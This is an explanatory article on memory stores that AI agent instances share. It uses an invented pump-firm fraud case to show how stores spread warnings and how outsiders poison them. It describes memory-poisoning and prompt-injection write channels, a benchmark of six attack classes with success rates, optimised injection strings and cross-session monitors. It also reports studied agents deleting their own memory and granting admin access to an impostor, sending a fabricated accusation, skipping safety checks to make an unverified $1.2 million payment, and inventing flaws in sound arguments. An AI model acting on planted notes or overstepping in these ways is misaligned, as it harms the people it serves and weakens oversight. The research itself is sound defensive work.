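# Notes shared between AI agent instances: how they spread warnings and how they are poisoned

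## What shared notes are and who reads them

A shared note is a text that one run of an AI agent writes, or that someone writes for it, and that another run reads. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing what to do next. Each run is called an instance. It has its own working text and no memory of other runs except what it reads. A shared note can be a memory entry, a log line, a handover summary or a review of a tool. The file, database, log or registry that holds the notes is called the store.

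Later instances can read the store instead of relearning what earlier ones found out. An instance can also leave a warning, which here means a note that a named person, tool, service or agent has behaved badly or may do so. Overseers, the people or organisations responsible for what the agents do, can read the same notes to see what the agents ran into. But anyone who gets text into the store can reach every instance that reads from it.

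In an invented example, a pump manufacturer starts a new instance of its AI purchasing agent for each order or invoice. Several instances run at once, and all of them read and write the same store of notes on suppliers. One instance receives an email, apparently from a supplier called Tarn Valley Fasteners, asking the firm to send future payments to a new bank account. The instance asks a human buyer to call the number on the signed contract, and Tarn Valley says it did not send the email. The instance now has good reason to warn the others, because one of them may receive the same forgery and not check it. But a careless note could lead the firm to stop buying from Tarn Valley, which did nothing wrong.

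### Why an instance starts with nothing

Training sets a language model's parameters, and they do not change while the agent works. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), treats memory as what lets such a static model adapt at all. Anything an instance knows beyond its training has to be in its context window, the text the model can take in at one time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts every session with a fresh window. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's engineers as saying that on long projects "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

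An agent can start a new conversation with no memory of the last one, as *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, shows. Twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that ran around the clock with email, chat and file access. In February 2026, one agent spent part of a night in a group channel explaining to a researcher why its email was broken. The next morning, the researcher asked it in a private channel whether it remembered. The agent replied that it had no memory of the conversation and kept only what was in its memory files. When the researcher posted the transcript, the agent promptly listed the mistakes it had made the night before.

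### How stored text gets back in

The agents in that study ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging channels, tools, a scheduler and a folder of plain text files. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, "The model only remembers what gets saved to disk". OpenClaw stores this memory in four kinds of file.

| File | What it holds | When an instance reads it |
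|---|---|---|
| USER.md | The user's standing preferences, written as directives | At the start of a session |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions, in short form | At the start of a private session with the owner |
| Daily notes, one or more files per date | Observations, session summaries, raw context | Today's and yesterday's at a fresh start, older ones through search |
| DREAMS.md | A diary of the background process that condenses the notes | Meant for human review |

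Files that load at every start are the surest route for a warning, but they take up room in the context window. If MEMORY.md outgrows its budget, OpenClaw keeps the whole file on disk but shortens the copy that goes into context, so a warning in the part that was cut may never reach the model. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, the default set of instructions for an agent, also restricts MEMORY.md to private sessions and forbids loading it in group chats. Shapira and colleagues examined the February version and concluded that the software did not insert the daily notes into context at all. The default instructions only told the agent to read them. An agent can skip a file it has only been told to read, so anyone auditing a store needs to know whether the software inserts the notes or leaves the agent to read them.

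An instance finds older notes only if it searches for them. OpenClaw's search combines keyword matching with similarity of meaning. To compare meanings, a separate model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with related meanings get similar numbers, and the search returns the passages closest to the query. An instance that looks up "Tarn Valley payment" can therefore find a note about "altered account details" that contains none of the words in the query.

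The third route is the summary. When a conversation nears the limit of the window, the software replaces older turns with a shorter account of them and keeps the recent ones. OpenClaw's *Compaction* describes this step in detail. OpenClaw caps the summarising model's input at 160,000 characters, gives half of that to the newest messages, and usually trims a long tool result to 2,000 characters taken from its beginning and end. If the forged email sat in the middle of a long inbox listing, the line with the false account number could drop out of the instance's context, though the full transcript stays on disk. Just before compaction, OpenClaw runs a silent extra turn that reminds the agent to save anything important to the daily note, and passing observations often become shared notes at this point.

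Notes can also move from one product to another. OpenClaw offers to import the memory files of three other agent products, Claude Code, Codex and Hermes, and makes them searchable without merging them into MEMORY.md. A note's reader may therefore be an instance of an agent that the writer never dealt with.

The text of a note is something for the model to consider, however it arrives. Anthropic describes Claude Code's memory as context rather than enforced configuration, and OpenClaw directs users who need a hard limit to approval settings and sandboxes. A note reading "do not change Tarn Valley's bank details" makes a wrong payment less likely but does not block it.

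### Kinds of store

The OpenClaw folder is a private memory that holds one agent's files for that agent's later instances. OpenClaw puts these files inside the operator's trust boundary, on the grounds that any process that can edit them already controls the agent's workspace.

The pump firm's store is a different kind of memory, one that an organisation shares among its agents. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a hosted version in which several agents work on the same store at once. A firm might make its organisation-wide store read-only and let agents write only to stores for individual users. The purchasing instance could not then post its warning to everyone; a person or some other process would have to. An audit log records which agent and session each memory came from, and Anthropic's *Using agent memory* adds that every change creates a permanent version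 of the entry.

*Always-On Agents*, a survey, explains why sharing alters the problem: *Always-On Agents* (2026) defines shared memory as lasting state that more than one party can read or write, and points out that a fact one agent writes may then act for another. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists four ways in which a fleet's common store goes wrong, and each has a plain counterpart at the pump firm:

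- Unauthorised leakage: a supplier's agent reads the firm's private notes on that supplier.
- Stale propagation: instances go on copying a warning after the matter is settled.
- Contradiction persistence: "account confirmed" and "account forged" both stay in the store, with nothing to show which is current.
- Provenance collapse: the warning survives and the record of who wrote it, when and from what source does not.

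A public review registry lets agents with different owners share notes. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) built one called Cairn, described in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*. An agent looks up a tool, data source or other agent in Cairn before using it and submits a rating afterwards. Anyone can read the registry, but writing to it requires a key. Cairn held 933 ratings of 218 tools and data sources when they ran their retrieval tests.

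Cairn is built on an event log that stores contributors' reports as they were before anyone condensed them. The log is append-only, meaning contributors can add entries but nobody can change or remove old ones, so the operators can recompute every score from the original ratings.

Message boards are the loosest kind of shared note. Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site that admits only AI agents, registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues. A post there becomes a shared note as soon as another instance reads it, whether or not the poster intended that.

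*Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead sorts memory by function, into agent-local, shared institutional, archive and project-continuity memory. It mainly argues that rules for shared memory work as a selection regime, so whoever sets them influences what later agents inherit.

### What a store keeps and who may write to it

Chard and colleagues classify agent memory along two axes, and their scheme works well for shared notes. The first axis is the kind of content stored. Episodic memory holds events, such as "an email on 4 March asked us to pay Tarn Valley at a new account; the supplier denied sending it." Semantic memory holds judgements drawn from events, such as "someone is impersonating Tarn Valley." Procedural memory holds ways of doing things, such as "before changing bank details, ring the number on the contract." A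 reader can check the episodic note against the email and the call to the supplier. The semantic note is shorter and easier to act on, but the reader has to accept someone else's inference.

The other axis is who may write notes, which can be one agent, one organisation, or an open community of agents that share an environment. The same record could sit at any of these levels, but on their account the trust between contributors changes. The pump firm's instances all answer to one employer, whereas contributors to a public registry have no common authority and some may be lying.

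Notes about an outside party are more worth sharing widely than notes about an agent's own task, which often transfer poorly. An observation about an outside party holds for anyone who deals with it, so a warning about the forged email could help other customers of Tarn Valley, who may get one too. If firms pooled their reports, the reports could corroborate one another and cover suppliers that a given firm has never used. Pooling would also let in strangers' reports, which is why Cairn limits how far a single rating can move a score.

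Hu and colleagues instead divide the contents into factual memory (knowledge of users and the environment), experiential memory (what improves problem-solving) and working memory (the current task). That is reasonable for one agent's memory, but dividing shared notes into events, judgements and procedures is more useful because it separates what a writer saw from what the writer concluded.

### Writing, condensing, recalling, forgetting

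Notes in any of these stores can be written, condensed and recalled. An agent can choose to write a note, or the note can be written automatically. Condensing turns many notes into fewer. OpenClaw does this in a background process called dreaming, which scores recent notes and promotes the ones that qualify into MEMORY.md. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announces a process of the same name that draws lessons from the sessions of several agents, and customers can choose to review its changes before they take effect. Recalling brings a note back into some instance's context.

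Removing information from memory takes more than deleting the original note, because condensed copies remain. OpenClaw has a command that removes entries it can trace to a chosen session and then marks the session so that later processing does not bring them back. Removal is harder when several agents share notes. *Always-On Agents* says a deletion has to reach every derived copy in every agent that read the original, and research on shared memory rarely tests for this. If the pump firm's instance had blamed Tarn Valley by mistake, removing its note would leave the accusation in every summary that had included it.

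Hu and colleagues write the cycle as functions. Formation takes the memory $M_t$ at time $t$ and whatever the agent has just produced or received, $\phi_t$, and yields candidate entries, $F(M_t, \phi_t)$. Evolution, $E$, merges the candidates with the rest, resolves conflicts and discards what has little use, which gives $M_{t+1}$. Retrieval supplies agent $i$ with a selection,

$$m_t^i = R(M_t, o_t^i, Q),$$

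where $o_t^i$ is what the agent observes at that moment and $Q$ is its task. The agent then acts according to its policy $\pi_i$, the rule that leads from inputs to an action:

$$a_t = \pi_i(o_t^i, m_t^i, Q).$$

Even if an outsider cannot alter what agent $i$ observes or what task it has, an outsider who can change $M$ may change $m_t^i$ and therefore the agent's action. In a shared store, every agent reads from the same $M$.

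### Three attacks

Prompt injection is text that someone puts in material an agent reads, intending the agent to obey it as an instruction. It is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. The email to the pump firm began as ordinary fraud, the kind that also fools human clerks. It would also be prompt injection if it contained a passage written to look like an order to the agent from the firm's own finance department.

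Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile content into a store so that it affects later instances. O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, quotes David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia, who says that the effect of a prompt injection typically ends with the conversation, while a planted memory may come back weeks later in a conversation the attacker has no part in. The planted text need not look like an instruction, and a false statement such as "Tarn Valley confirmed its new account by phone" may do more damage than a command.

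In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many independent contributors to outvote the honest ones. This matters wherever a store judges a claim by how many contributors support it. A competitor of Tarn Valley could open forty accounts in a public registry and report a bad experience from each, and a reader who treats agreement between strangers as corroboration would mistake the reports for independent evidence.

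### Belief is what makes a note useful

The purchasing instance's warning works only if an instance that never saw the email or heard the phone call believes the note and acts on it. An attacker who plants a note relies on the same trust, and the false note can be worded identically to a real warning. "Payment request from Tarn Valley is fraudulent, do not pay" might come from the instance that checked, or from someone who wants the firm to stop paying an honest supplier.

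If instances ignore every note they cannot confirm, each has to discover the forgery for itself, and one may fail to. But if they accept every note, a single successful write can affect a huge number of them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, compares this in its security guidance to an intruder moving from machine to machine inside a network, since with one common pool "one affected write becomes every agent's input". It advises dividing memory by session, user, customer, agent or group, and making access across the divisions an exception that someone must grant. The advice is sound, but separating the memory of agents that buy fasteners from that of agents that pay invoices blocks genuine warnings as well as planted notes.

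Hard controls make a firm less dependent on instances believing the notes they read. If the payment system refuses any change of bank details until a human buyer approves it, the firm has that protection whether or not an instance has read the warning. But such controls cover only the actions that somebody foresaw. For other information in the store, such as which supplier ships late or whose catalogue contains hidden instructions, an instance has little to rely on except the note and whatever it can learn about its source.

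## Writing a warning that later instances can find and use

*Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues, describes six agents, four using Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran on its own virtual machine, where it could run any command and rewrite any file in its workspace, including its own instructions. Each had an owner who set it up, but other researchers and agents could also write to it by email or on Discord. OpenClaw's security advice is not to let strangers reach an agent like this. The researchers looked for what can go wrong and did not estimate how often it does. Two of their cases are about warnings.

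In one case, a researcher kept asking an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash treated the requests as suspicious and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again. Ash noticed that the account's user ID, which stays the same when the display name changes, was not Chris's, and refused. Then the researcher opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not access the earlier conversation or the suspicions raised in it from there, and it took the display name and the tone of the messages as proof of ownership. It deleted the files that held its memory and instructions on the impostor's orders, and gave the impostor administrative access.

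Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's standing instructions, so that every session can check who is speaking. That would probably have been enough here, though not every platform has such an ID. A warning about the impostor could also have worked if it had named the account's ID, since "Beware of Chris" would have pointed to the owner. The warning would also have had to be stored where Ash could not delete it, or one successful impersonation would have removed it for every later session.

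In the other case, a researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira did it. When their owner reminded both to catch up on their email, each posted a summary of its recent work in a shared channel, and Doug read Mira's. Without any prompting, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was taking the same steps with both of them, starting with a normal research conversation, then asking for a directory listing, then asking them to move files and show the result. Mira agreed and said it would stop complying with the researcher's file requests.

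The investigators looked for this new policy in Mira's memory files and found no lasting entry, so a later instance of Mira might have moved the next file. Doug's warning usefully listed what the researcher had done, which Mira could compare with its own experience, but it stayed in a chat channel. When an agent says it has learned something, an auditor should check that it has also written it down. A written entry would also let the owner see the change, which may matter because an agent can pass on a false warning just as readily. Ash, for example, later sent a fabricated accusation to its whole mailing list.

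### Signs that no single session shows

Doug could warn Mira because it had seen the whole pattern itself, but sometimes each instance sees only part of one. Suppose a fraudster asks one of the pump firm's purchasing instances who approves changes to supplier records, asks another which invoices the firm pays without a phone call, and sends a third a new account number. The first two instances have no reason to write a warning. But if each of them logs the question and who asked it, a later reader can connect the three requests.

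Attackers already split up tasks in this way to get past AI safeguards. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign, detected in September 2025, in which attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. According to Anthropic, they divided the work into "small, seemingly innocent tasks" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives a more everyday example, in which people sought remote jobs under fake identities and asked a model for cover letters and interview answers. Each request looks harmless on its own, so the paper argues for detecting misuse across separate conversations.

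Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much a record across sessions helps. They tested detectors on 336 scenarios, some harmless and the rest attacks split over several sessions. A detector that judged each session by itself was right in 96.2% of its alarms but caught only 44.6% of the attacks. Their own detector, Magnet, caught 75.0%.

Magnet starts from a list of the components that experts think each kind of attack needs. For each session $j$, a language model reads what the AI system produced and marks which components are in it, which gives a row of zeros and ones, $v_j$. The user's record after $n$ sessions is

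$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n,$$

where $\lor$ means "or": a component counts as present once any session has supplied it. Magnet raises an alarm when $V$ covers a set share of the components of some attack. Repeated sessions add nothing to $V$, so an attacker gains little by flooding the record. When Isak and Dressman copied one session's messages 25 times, Magnet's detection rate fell from 73% to 66%. A rival detector that kept only the 20 most suspicious messages fell from 59% to 43%, because the copies crowded out the rest of the attack. But Magnet can only find attacks whose components somebody listed beforehand, and the test covered just two kinds of harm.

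Magnet also assumes that the attacker uses a single account. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor on attacks spread over many accounts. The monitor groups similar requests from different users as they arrive. When a group contains enough mildly suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attacks, while a monitor that looked at one conversation at a time caught 55% with the same number of false alarms. It also caught attacks about 30% earlier. The gain is useful but modest, and they found that it narrows as the harmless traffic becomes very large. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue for a more basic limit in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, which is that a record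 across sessions helps only as far as the service can link the requests to one actor.

Keeping everything can make important evidence harder to find. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, used a language model to rewrite 26 attack scenarios so that the individual sessions looked innocent. A model that judged the sessions one by one caught 14 of the 26. The same model caught 13 when it had the complete log, and 19 when it had a selection of at most 50 high-ranking fragments. It also raised false alarms on 3 of 14 harmless but suspicious-looking scenarios with the selection, compared with 7 with the complete log. The complete logs fitted easily into the context window, so the model missed attacks even though it had all the evidence.

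The score of 14 is weak evidence about judging sessions one by one, because Azarafrooz designed the rewriting to fool that judge. The drop for the complete log is more informative, because the model had caught 23 of the 26 attacks before the rewriting. But the test was small and used models from only one company, and the model that read the selection also had a prompt adapted to the selection.

In each of these studies, software rather than the agents built the record from full logs, which is more dependable than relying on an instance to notice something and save it. The pump firm could likewise have software log a few kinds of event, such as every request that touches bank details, and record who made each request under an identifier that stays the same across sessions. The firm would then need a way to select entries from that log, because a reader who gets all of it may miss the pattern.

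### What a summary of a summary loses

Selecting and condensing notes can destroy a warning. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much an agent's successors lose when they get only a short note. Liu built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. In one, the agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to work out which settings and order of moves complete an operation. Each attempt at a world, called a life, is scored from 0 to 5.

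The rules of each world fit into 300 characters. A reference model reached the goal in 95.8% of lives when it was given the rules and in 0.6% when it wasn't. So if a 300-character note fails to help, neither the length nor the difficulty of the rules can explain the failure. The layout and starting values change with each life, so a successor cannot just copy its predecessor's moves.

Liu compared one agent that played eight lives and remembered all of them with a chain of eight agents. Each agent in the chain played one life and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. All six models learned less in the chain. By the eighth life, the chain typically did as well as the single agent had done after about four lives, or after three or fewer for two of the models. The chain lost between 19% and 48% of the single agent's improvement over an agent that knows nothing about the world.

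To find out where the loss came from, Liu added two more arrangements. These are the average scores for one of the stronger models, gpt-6.1-sol, over lives five to eight in the ten worlds where it lost most:

| Arrangement | What the writer of a note reads | What the next life starts with | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of notes ($R$) | The previous note and one life | A 300-character note | 1.65 |
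| Notes from the record ($C$) | The previous note and every life so far | A 300-character note | 3.47 |
| Full record ($F$) | No note | The record of every earlier life | 4.29 |
| One agent ($M$) | No note | Its own complete history | 4.24 |

The total loss splits into three parts:

$$M - R = (M - F) + (F - C) + (C - R)$$

$$2.59 = -0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82$$

In the worlds with the largest losses, handing over to a different agent caused no loss. Compressing the record once lost 0.82 points, and writing each note from the previous note lost another 1.82, or 70% of the total. Writing from the previous note accounted for 82% of the loss for gpt-6-astra, the strongest model, but only 40% for a weaker model that was also worse at summarising a full record. Across all 56 worlds, writing from the record instead regained 0.39 of the 0.64 points that gpt-6.1-sol had lost.

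Better instructions to the writer did not help. When Liu asked for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, the chain scored 1.57, slightly below the 1.65 for the plain request. Allowing a longer note of 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83. Liu's explanation is that writers pass on their conclusions, and no writer in the chain can yet conclude a rule that takes several lives to see. Writers leave out the observations that would have revealed the rule because they don't know they matter. The same could happen to the fraudster's questions at the pump firm if each instance passed on only what it considered important.

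Mistakes also tend to persist from one note to the next. When a note by gpt-6.1-sol stated a rule wrongly, the next note repeated the error in 60% of cases and corrected it in 16%. Only 6% of the rules in late notes were wrong, but even a few errors can do harm in a store of accusations. Liu's worlds are artificial, and the percentages will not carry over to supplier records. A simple remedy is for a firm to keep the original emails and call logs outside the context window and have the agent write each new summary from them.

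### Notes that grow broader than what happened

An instance that writes from first-hand experience can still make a note too general. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for its memory. The researchers then loaded the note into a fresh session with a simulated high-stakes task, where the agent should have asked the user or run a check before doing something irreversible.

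The agents almost never acted unsafely without notes. With notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the necessary question or check in 66% to 81% of trials, depending on the set of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 35% to 58%. One agent had noted after a clean-up that it should not ask for confirmation, and it later sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. Nobody had attacked these agents. The user's instruction was reasonable for the chore, and the agent wrote the note itself.

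Liang and colleagues define the error in terms of scope. Let $H$ be the original session and $\mathrm{sc}(H)$ the situations in which its lesson holds. Let $\mathrm{sc}(m)$ be the situations that the note $m$ covers as worded. The writer has overgeneralised if

$$\mathrm{sc}(m) \setminus \mathrm{sc}(H) \neq \varnothing,$$

that is, if the note covers at least one situation that the original lesson does not. By the researchers' rating, 93% of 599 notes were broader than the user's instruction.

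Precise wording may not be enough to make a note safe, because an agent can also apply a note more broadly than it was meant. When Liang and colleagues loaded the raw transcript of the chore, which keeps the original context, the two models still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of trials. Agents usually acted unsafely more often with notes than with transcripts, so wording matters, but the rated breadth of a note did not consistently predict how often they did so. Anyone auditing a store therefore has to test how agents behave with the notes loaded, as well as read the notes.

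Notes that call for more suspicion can backfire too. In another experiment, users complained that uncritical feedback had let their errors through, and the agents wrote notes about it. In later sessions, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. This is the closest the study comes to testing a warning about a supplier. If a note saying "someone forged an email from Tarn Valley" becomes "be suspicious of supplier emails", the purchasing agent may well start rejecting legitimate invoices.

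### Failures are harder to find than successes

A stored warning can't help an instance whose search doesn't find it. Chard and colleagues tested how well Cairn, their public review registry, finds the right entry from a description of a task. For 894 of its ratings, they used the recorded task as a search query and checked whether the results included the tool or data source that the agent had used. They left out each rating's own text, so a match had to come from other reviews. The right entry came first in 36% of searches and was among the first five in 65%.

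The results were much worse for tools and data sources with mostly negative ratings, where a warning would have mattered most. The right entry was in the top five for 34% of queries about them, against 72% for the others. Cairn searches by similarity of meaning, and reports of failure are less similar to a task description than accounts of success are. Someone who used a tool successfully tends to describe the job it did, whereas a complaint may be all about timeouts and error messages. Chard and colleagues conclude that an agent must not take a tool's absence from the results as evidence that the tool is safe.

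At the pump firm, an instance about to pay an invoice might search for "pay Tarn Valley invoice". A note about "a spoofed sender and a denied authorisation" could easily rank below a dozen notes on routine payments. The writer can help the note rank higher by naming the task where the warning matters, using the words a colleague doing that task would use. Filing the warning under the supplier's number is safer than relying on this kind of search, because the software can then look it up each time an instance opens one of that supplier's invoices.

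Cairn also allows direct lookup by identifier, and its rules for identifiers are worth copying. It treats superficial variants, such as the same web service with a different sorting option, as one entry, but gives distinct records their own entries. Grouping related entries raised the share of searches that returned the right answer in the top five from 65% to 84%. A firm that files some notes under "Tarn Valley", others under "TVF Ltd" and the rest under a vendor number will likewise miss some of its own warnings.

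### Cautionary replies on a message board

Agents sometimes warn each other without any system designed for it. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. They classed 18.4% of the posts as likely to prompt other agents to act. Those posts drew a higher proportion of cautionary replies than the rest, and hostile replies were rare in both groups. They interpret this as a sign that the community is beginning to police itself.

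A keyword count is limited evidence for that conclusion. A post counted as prompting action if it contained one word or phrase from a list that included "use", "run" and "should", which made longer posts more likely to qualify regardless of topic. A comment counted as cautionary if it contained a term such as "unsafe" or "risky". The method cannot recognise sarcasm or establish whether the original advice was dangerous. Manik and Wang also had no data on whether any agent followed the advice or heeded the caution. There were so few comments that at least 85% of the posts had none in the data.

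*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) gives a less encouraging picture from a larger sample of 137,485 posts. Among replies to posts classed as attacks, 7.5% were defensive, such as warnings or reports, 4.9% went along with the attack, and 17.0% discussed it as an interesting philosophical question. This study also relied on pattern matching, so the exact shares are uncertain. But even if agents do warn each other on Moltbook, a warning in a reply helps only those who open that thread, not an instance that meets the same bad advice somewhere else.

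### The bank-details warning, badly and well written

Suppose the purchasing instance that received the forged email leaves this note:

> Tarn Valley Fasteners is a scam. Never pay them.

The note is short and clear, but it accuses the wrong party. An instance that doubts the note has nothing to check, and no one can tell when it stops being true. A better version has seven parts:

| Part | Entry |
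|---|---|
| Subject | The sender of email M-2217, who posed as Tarn Valley Fasteners (vendor V-0418). This is not a complaint about the vendor. |
| Observation | The email asked us to send future payments for V-0418 to a new bank account. Tarn Valley told us by phone that it had not sent the email. |
| Evidence | Email M-2217 in the mail archive; call record C-0093. The buyer took the phone number from the signed contract. |
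| Author | Purchasing agent, session 5531. Human buyer D. Marsh made the call. |
| Date | 4 March 2026 |
| Expiry | Review by 4 June 2026. D. Marsh decides whether to renew. |
| Recommended action | Before changing bank details for V-0418, ask a human buyer to call the number on the contract. Continue to order as usual and pay to the existing account. |

The subject line needs two identifiers because the party named on the email isn't the one that behaved badly. The vendor number makes the warning appear when an instance deals with Tarn Valley, and the email's number leads to the sender.

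The observation contains only what the instance and the buyer saw and heard. Tarn Valley's email account may have been hacked, but nobody has checked, so the observation leaves that out. If an instance later finds out, it can add a separate note and leave the original unchanged.

The evidence should include the source of the phone number because a check is only as reliable as the channel it uses. In another case that Shapira and colleagues describe, someone told Doug and Mira that an impostor had taken over their owner's Discord account. The agents asked that same account whether it still belonged to their owner, and accepted the answer. They happened to be right, but an impostor would have given the same answer. Calling a number in the suspicious email would be the same mistake.

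An expiry date keeps an old suspicion from counting forever. When Brown and colleagues had people attack their monitor for two months, ambiguous examples stayed in its memory too long and caused many false alarms. At the pump firm, the recommendation should expire but the record of the email and the call should stay, because a later instance may need the first forgery to make sense of a second one a year later.

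The recommended action covers one decision about one supplier and includes what should continue unchanged. It names the task in plain words that a search can match, "changing bank details". None of the studies above tested a warning with all seven parts, and an agent may still apply it too broadly. The warning is also many times longer than the bad version, which matters if the store holds hundreds of such notes. When an instance opens an invoice, the software could load only the subject and the recommended action, leaving the other five parts available to any instance or person who wants to check them.

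## Finding the routes by which outsiders can write to the store

The warning about the Tarn Valley forgery came from an instance that had the facts checked. Someone outside the pump firm could get an equally neat note into the same store without a password, because the agents write the notes, and some of what they read in emails, catalogues and web pages ends up in them. Any route by which text reaches the store is a write path, so a list of the accounts that can edit the store covers only some of them.

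In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) set out to map the other routes. They assume an attacker who cannot read or edit the store, change the agent's instructions or pose as its user. The attacker can only place text where the agent will come across it during normal work, for example on a web page or in an email.

### Four ways an agent comes to save something

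Dash and colleagues distinguish four write channels by what sets off the saving and what decides the content:

- Explicit instruction: the agent reads a sentence telling it to remember something and saves it as worded. The firm's buyer might write such a sentence, but so might the sender of an email.
- Standing policy: the agent's own instructions tell it to keep whatever seems useful, and the model decides what qualifies. A supplier's PDF describing an invented "standard procedure" for refunds may well qualify.
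- Compaction: the model that summarises a long or finished conversation decides what was important.
- Experience turned into procedure: some agents, such as the open-source Hermes, finish a task and then write down the steps as a reusable skill. If a supplier's web portal slipped an extra step into the task, the step can become part of the skill.

An outsider can dictate the wording only through the first channel. In the other three, the model composes the note, so planted content can be phrased like everything else the agent writes.

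The same paper lists nine weaknesses that leave these channels open. Two are in the model, which cannot reliably separate instructions from the other text it reads and loses track of where a statement came from. Two more are in the prompts. The rule for what to save is vague, and the compaction prompt includes no instruction for the summariser to treat outside text differently.

The remaining five are in the surrounding software. Nothing checks a note after the agent decides to save it. Text from every source shares one context window. An outsider can influence when compaction happens by sending long text. Nothing inspects a new skill before the agent files it. And where an agent revises its own skills, each run without an error counts as evidence that the steps are right, so later versions may build on a planted skill. Seven of the nine weaknesses therefore come from prompts and software,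 which the pump firm or its vendor can change without waiting for a better model.

### Six kinds of attack on two agents

To measure how much these weaknesses matter, Dash and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,240 test cases. In each, the agent does an ordinary task with material that contains the attacker's text. A language model then checks whether the store holds the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. In a new session, the agent gets a related question, and the test records whether its answer or action follows the planted note.

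In the table, the first figure for each agent is the share of cases in which the text reached the store. The second is the share of those stored notes that later changed what the agent did. The product of the two is the share of all cases in which both happened.

| Attack class | What the outsider supplies | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | A sentence telling the agent to remember something | 18% × 44% = 8% | 43% × 86% = 37% |
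| Conditional command | An instruction that takes effect when the user gives a common reply, such as agreeing | 68% × 14% = 9% | 76% × 93% = 70% |
| Repetition before compaction | One claim repeated until the summariser takes it to be important | 45% × 11% = 5% | 85% × 70% = 59% |
| Plausible fact | False information that fits the agent's rule for what to keep | 8% × 6% = 0.5% | 65% × 42% = 27% |
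| False precedent | An invented record of a past task that went well | 32% × 12% = 4% | 73% × 35% = 26% |
| Planted procedure | A task with an extra step that ends up in a skill | Does not apply | 58% × 62% = 36% |

Both agents ran on the same model, so the gap between them comes from how they handle memory. Hermes saves more freely, and when a session starts, it puts a snapshot of its memory into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context window. Dash and colleagues say OpenClaw's second figures are low because it reads notes only when it searches for them. That explanation fits OpenClaw's daily notes better than its MEMORY.md file, which loads at the start of a private session.

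They also conclude that OpenClaw is more vulnerable to attacks with visible commands than to attacks disguised as ordinary information. The figures don't fully support this, since OpenClaw stored false precedents more often than explicit commands. An auditor who searches a store for words like "remember" and "always" would miss the false precedents.

The test used only GPT-OSS-120B, and another model could give quite different rates. For email, Slack and web browsing, the test pasted the hostile text next to the user's request and labelled it as untrusted. A deployed agent would have fetched the text with a tool. The label may have made the agents more careful than they would be in deployment.

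### Stored, retrieved and acted on

Every one of these attacks has to pass the same stages. The text must get into the store ($S$), some later instance must retrieve it ($R$), and that instance must act on it ($A$). The overall rate is a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(S)\,P(R \mid S)\,P(A \mid S, R)$$

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report figures in *InjecMEM* that show the multiplication. Their attacker sends the agent a single message, meant to make it give a chosen answer whenever anyone later asks about a chosen topic, such as health. One part of the message contains many words people use when asking about the topic, so that the search will find the message. The other part is a short string that an optimisation program has tuned to push the model towards the chosen answer.

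They tested it on MemoryOS, a memory system that logs every exchange, so storage is certain. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Later questions on the topic retrieved the planted message 46.5% of the time, and when they did, the agent gave the chosen answer 76.6% of the time:

$$1 \times 0.465 \times 0.766 = 0.356$$

The attack therefore worked on 35.6% of the questions. For MemGPT, another memory system, the same calculation gives $1 \times 0.372 \times 0.486$, or about 18%. Retrieval also weakened as conversations accumulated. The planted message came up for 52% to 75% of first questions on a topic, depending on the topic, but for only 30% to 47% over the first fifty.

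InjecMEM needs only one message, but the attacker must have the model's parameters to tune the string, which makes the attack less of a threat to a deployed agent. A string tuned on the 7-billion-parameter model never worked on the 3- and 14-billion-parameter models in the same family. A string tuned on two sizes at once worked on both, so an agent built on a popular open model is more exposed than one whose model the attacker has to guess.

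The equation also helps in interpreting published results, because studies use "attack success rate" for different stages. Dash and colleagues use it for storage alone, while Tian and colleagues use it for the last stage. A reported rate of 90% may therefore describe an attack that rarely works from start to finish.

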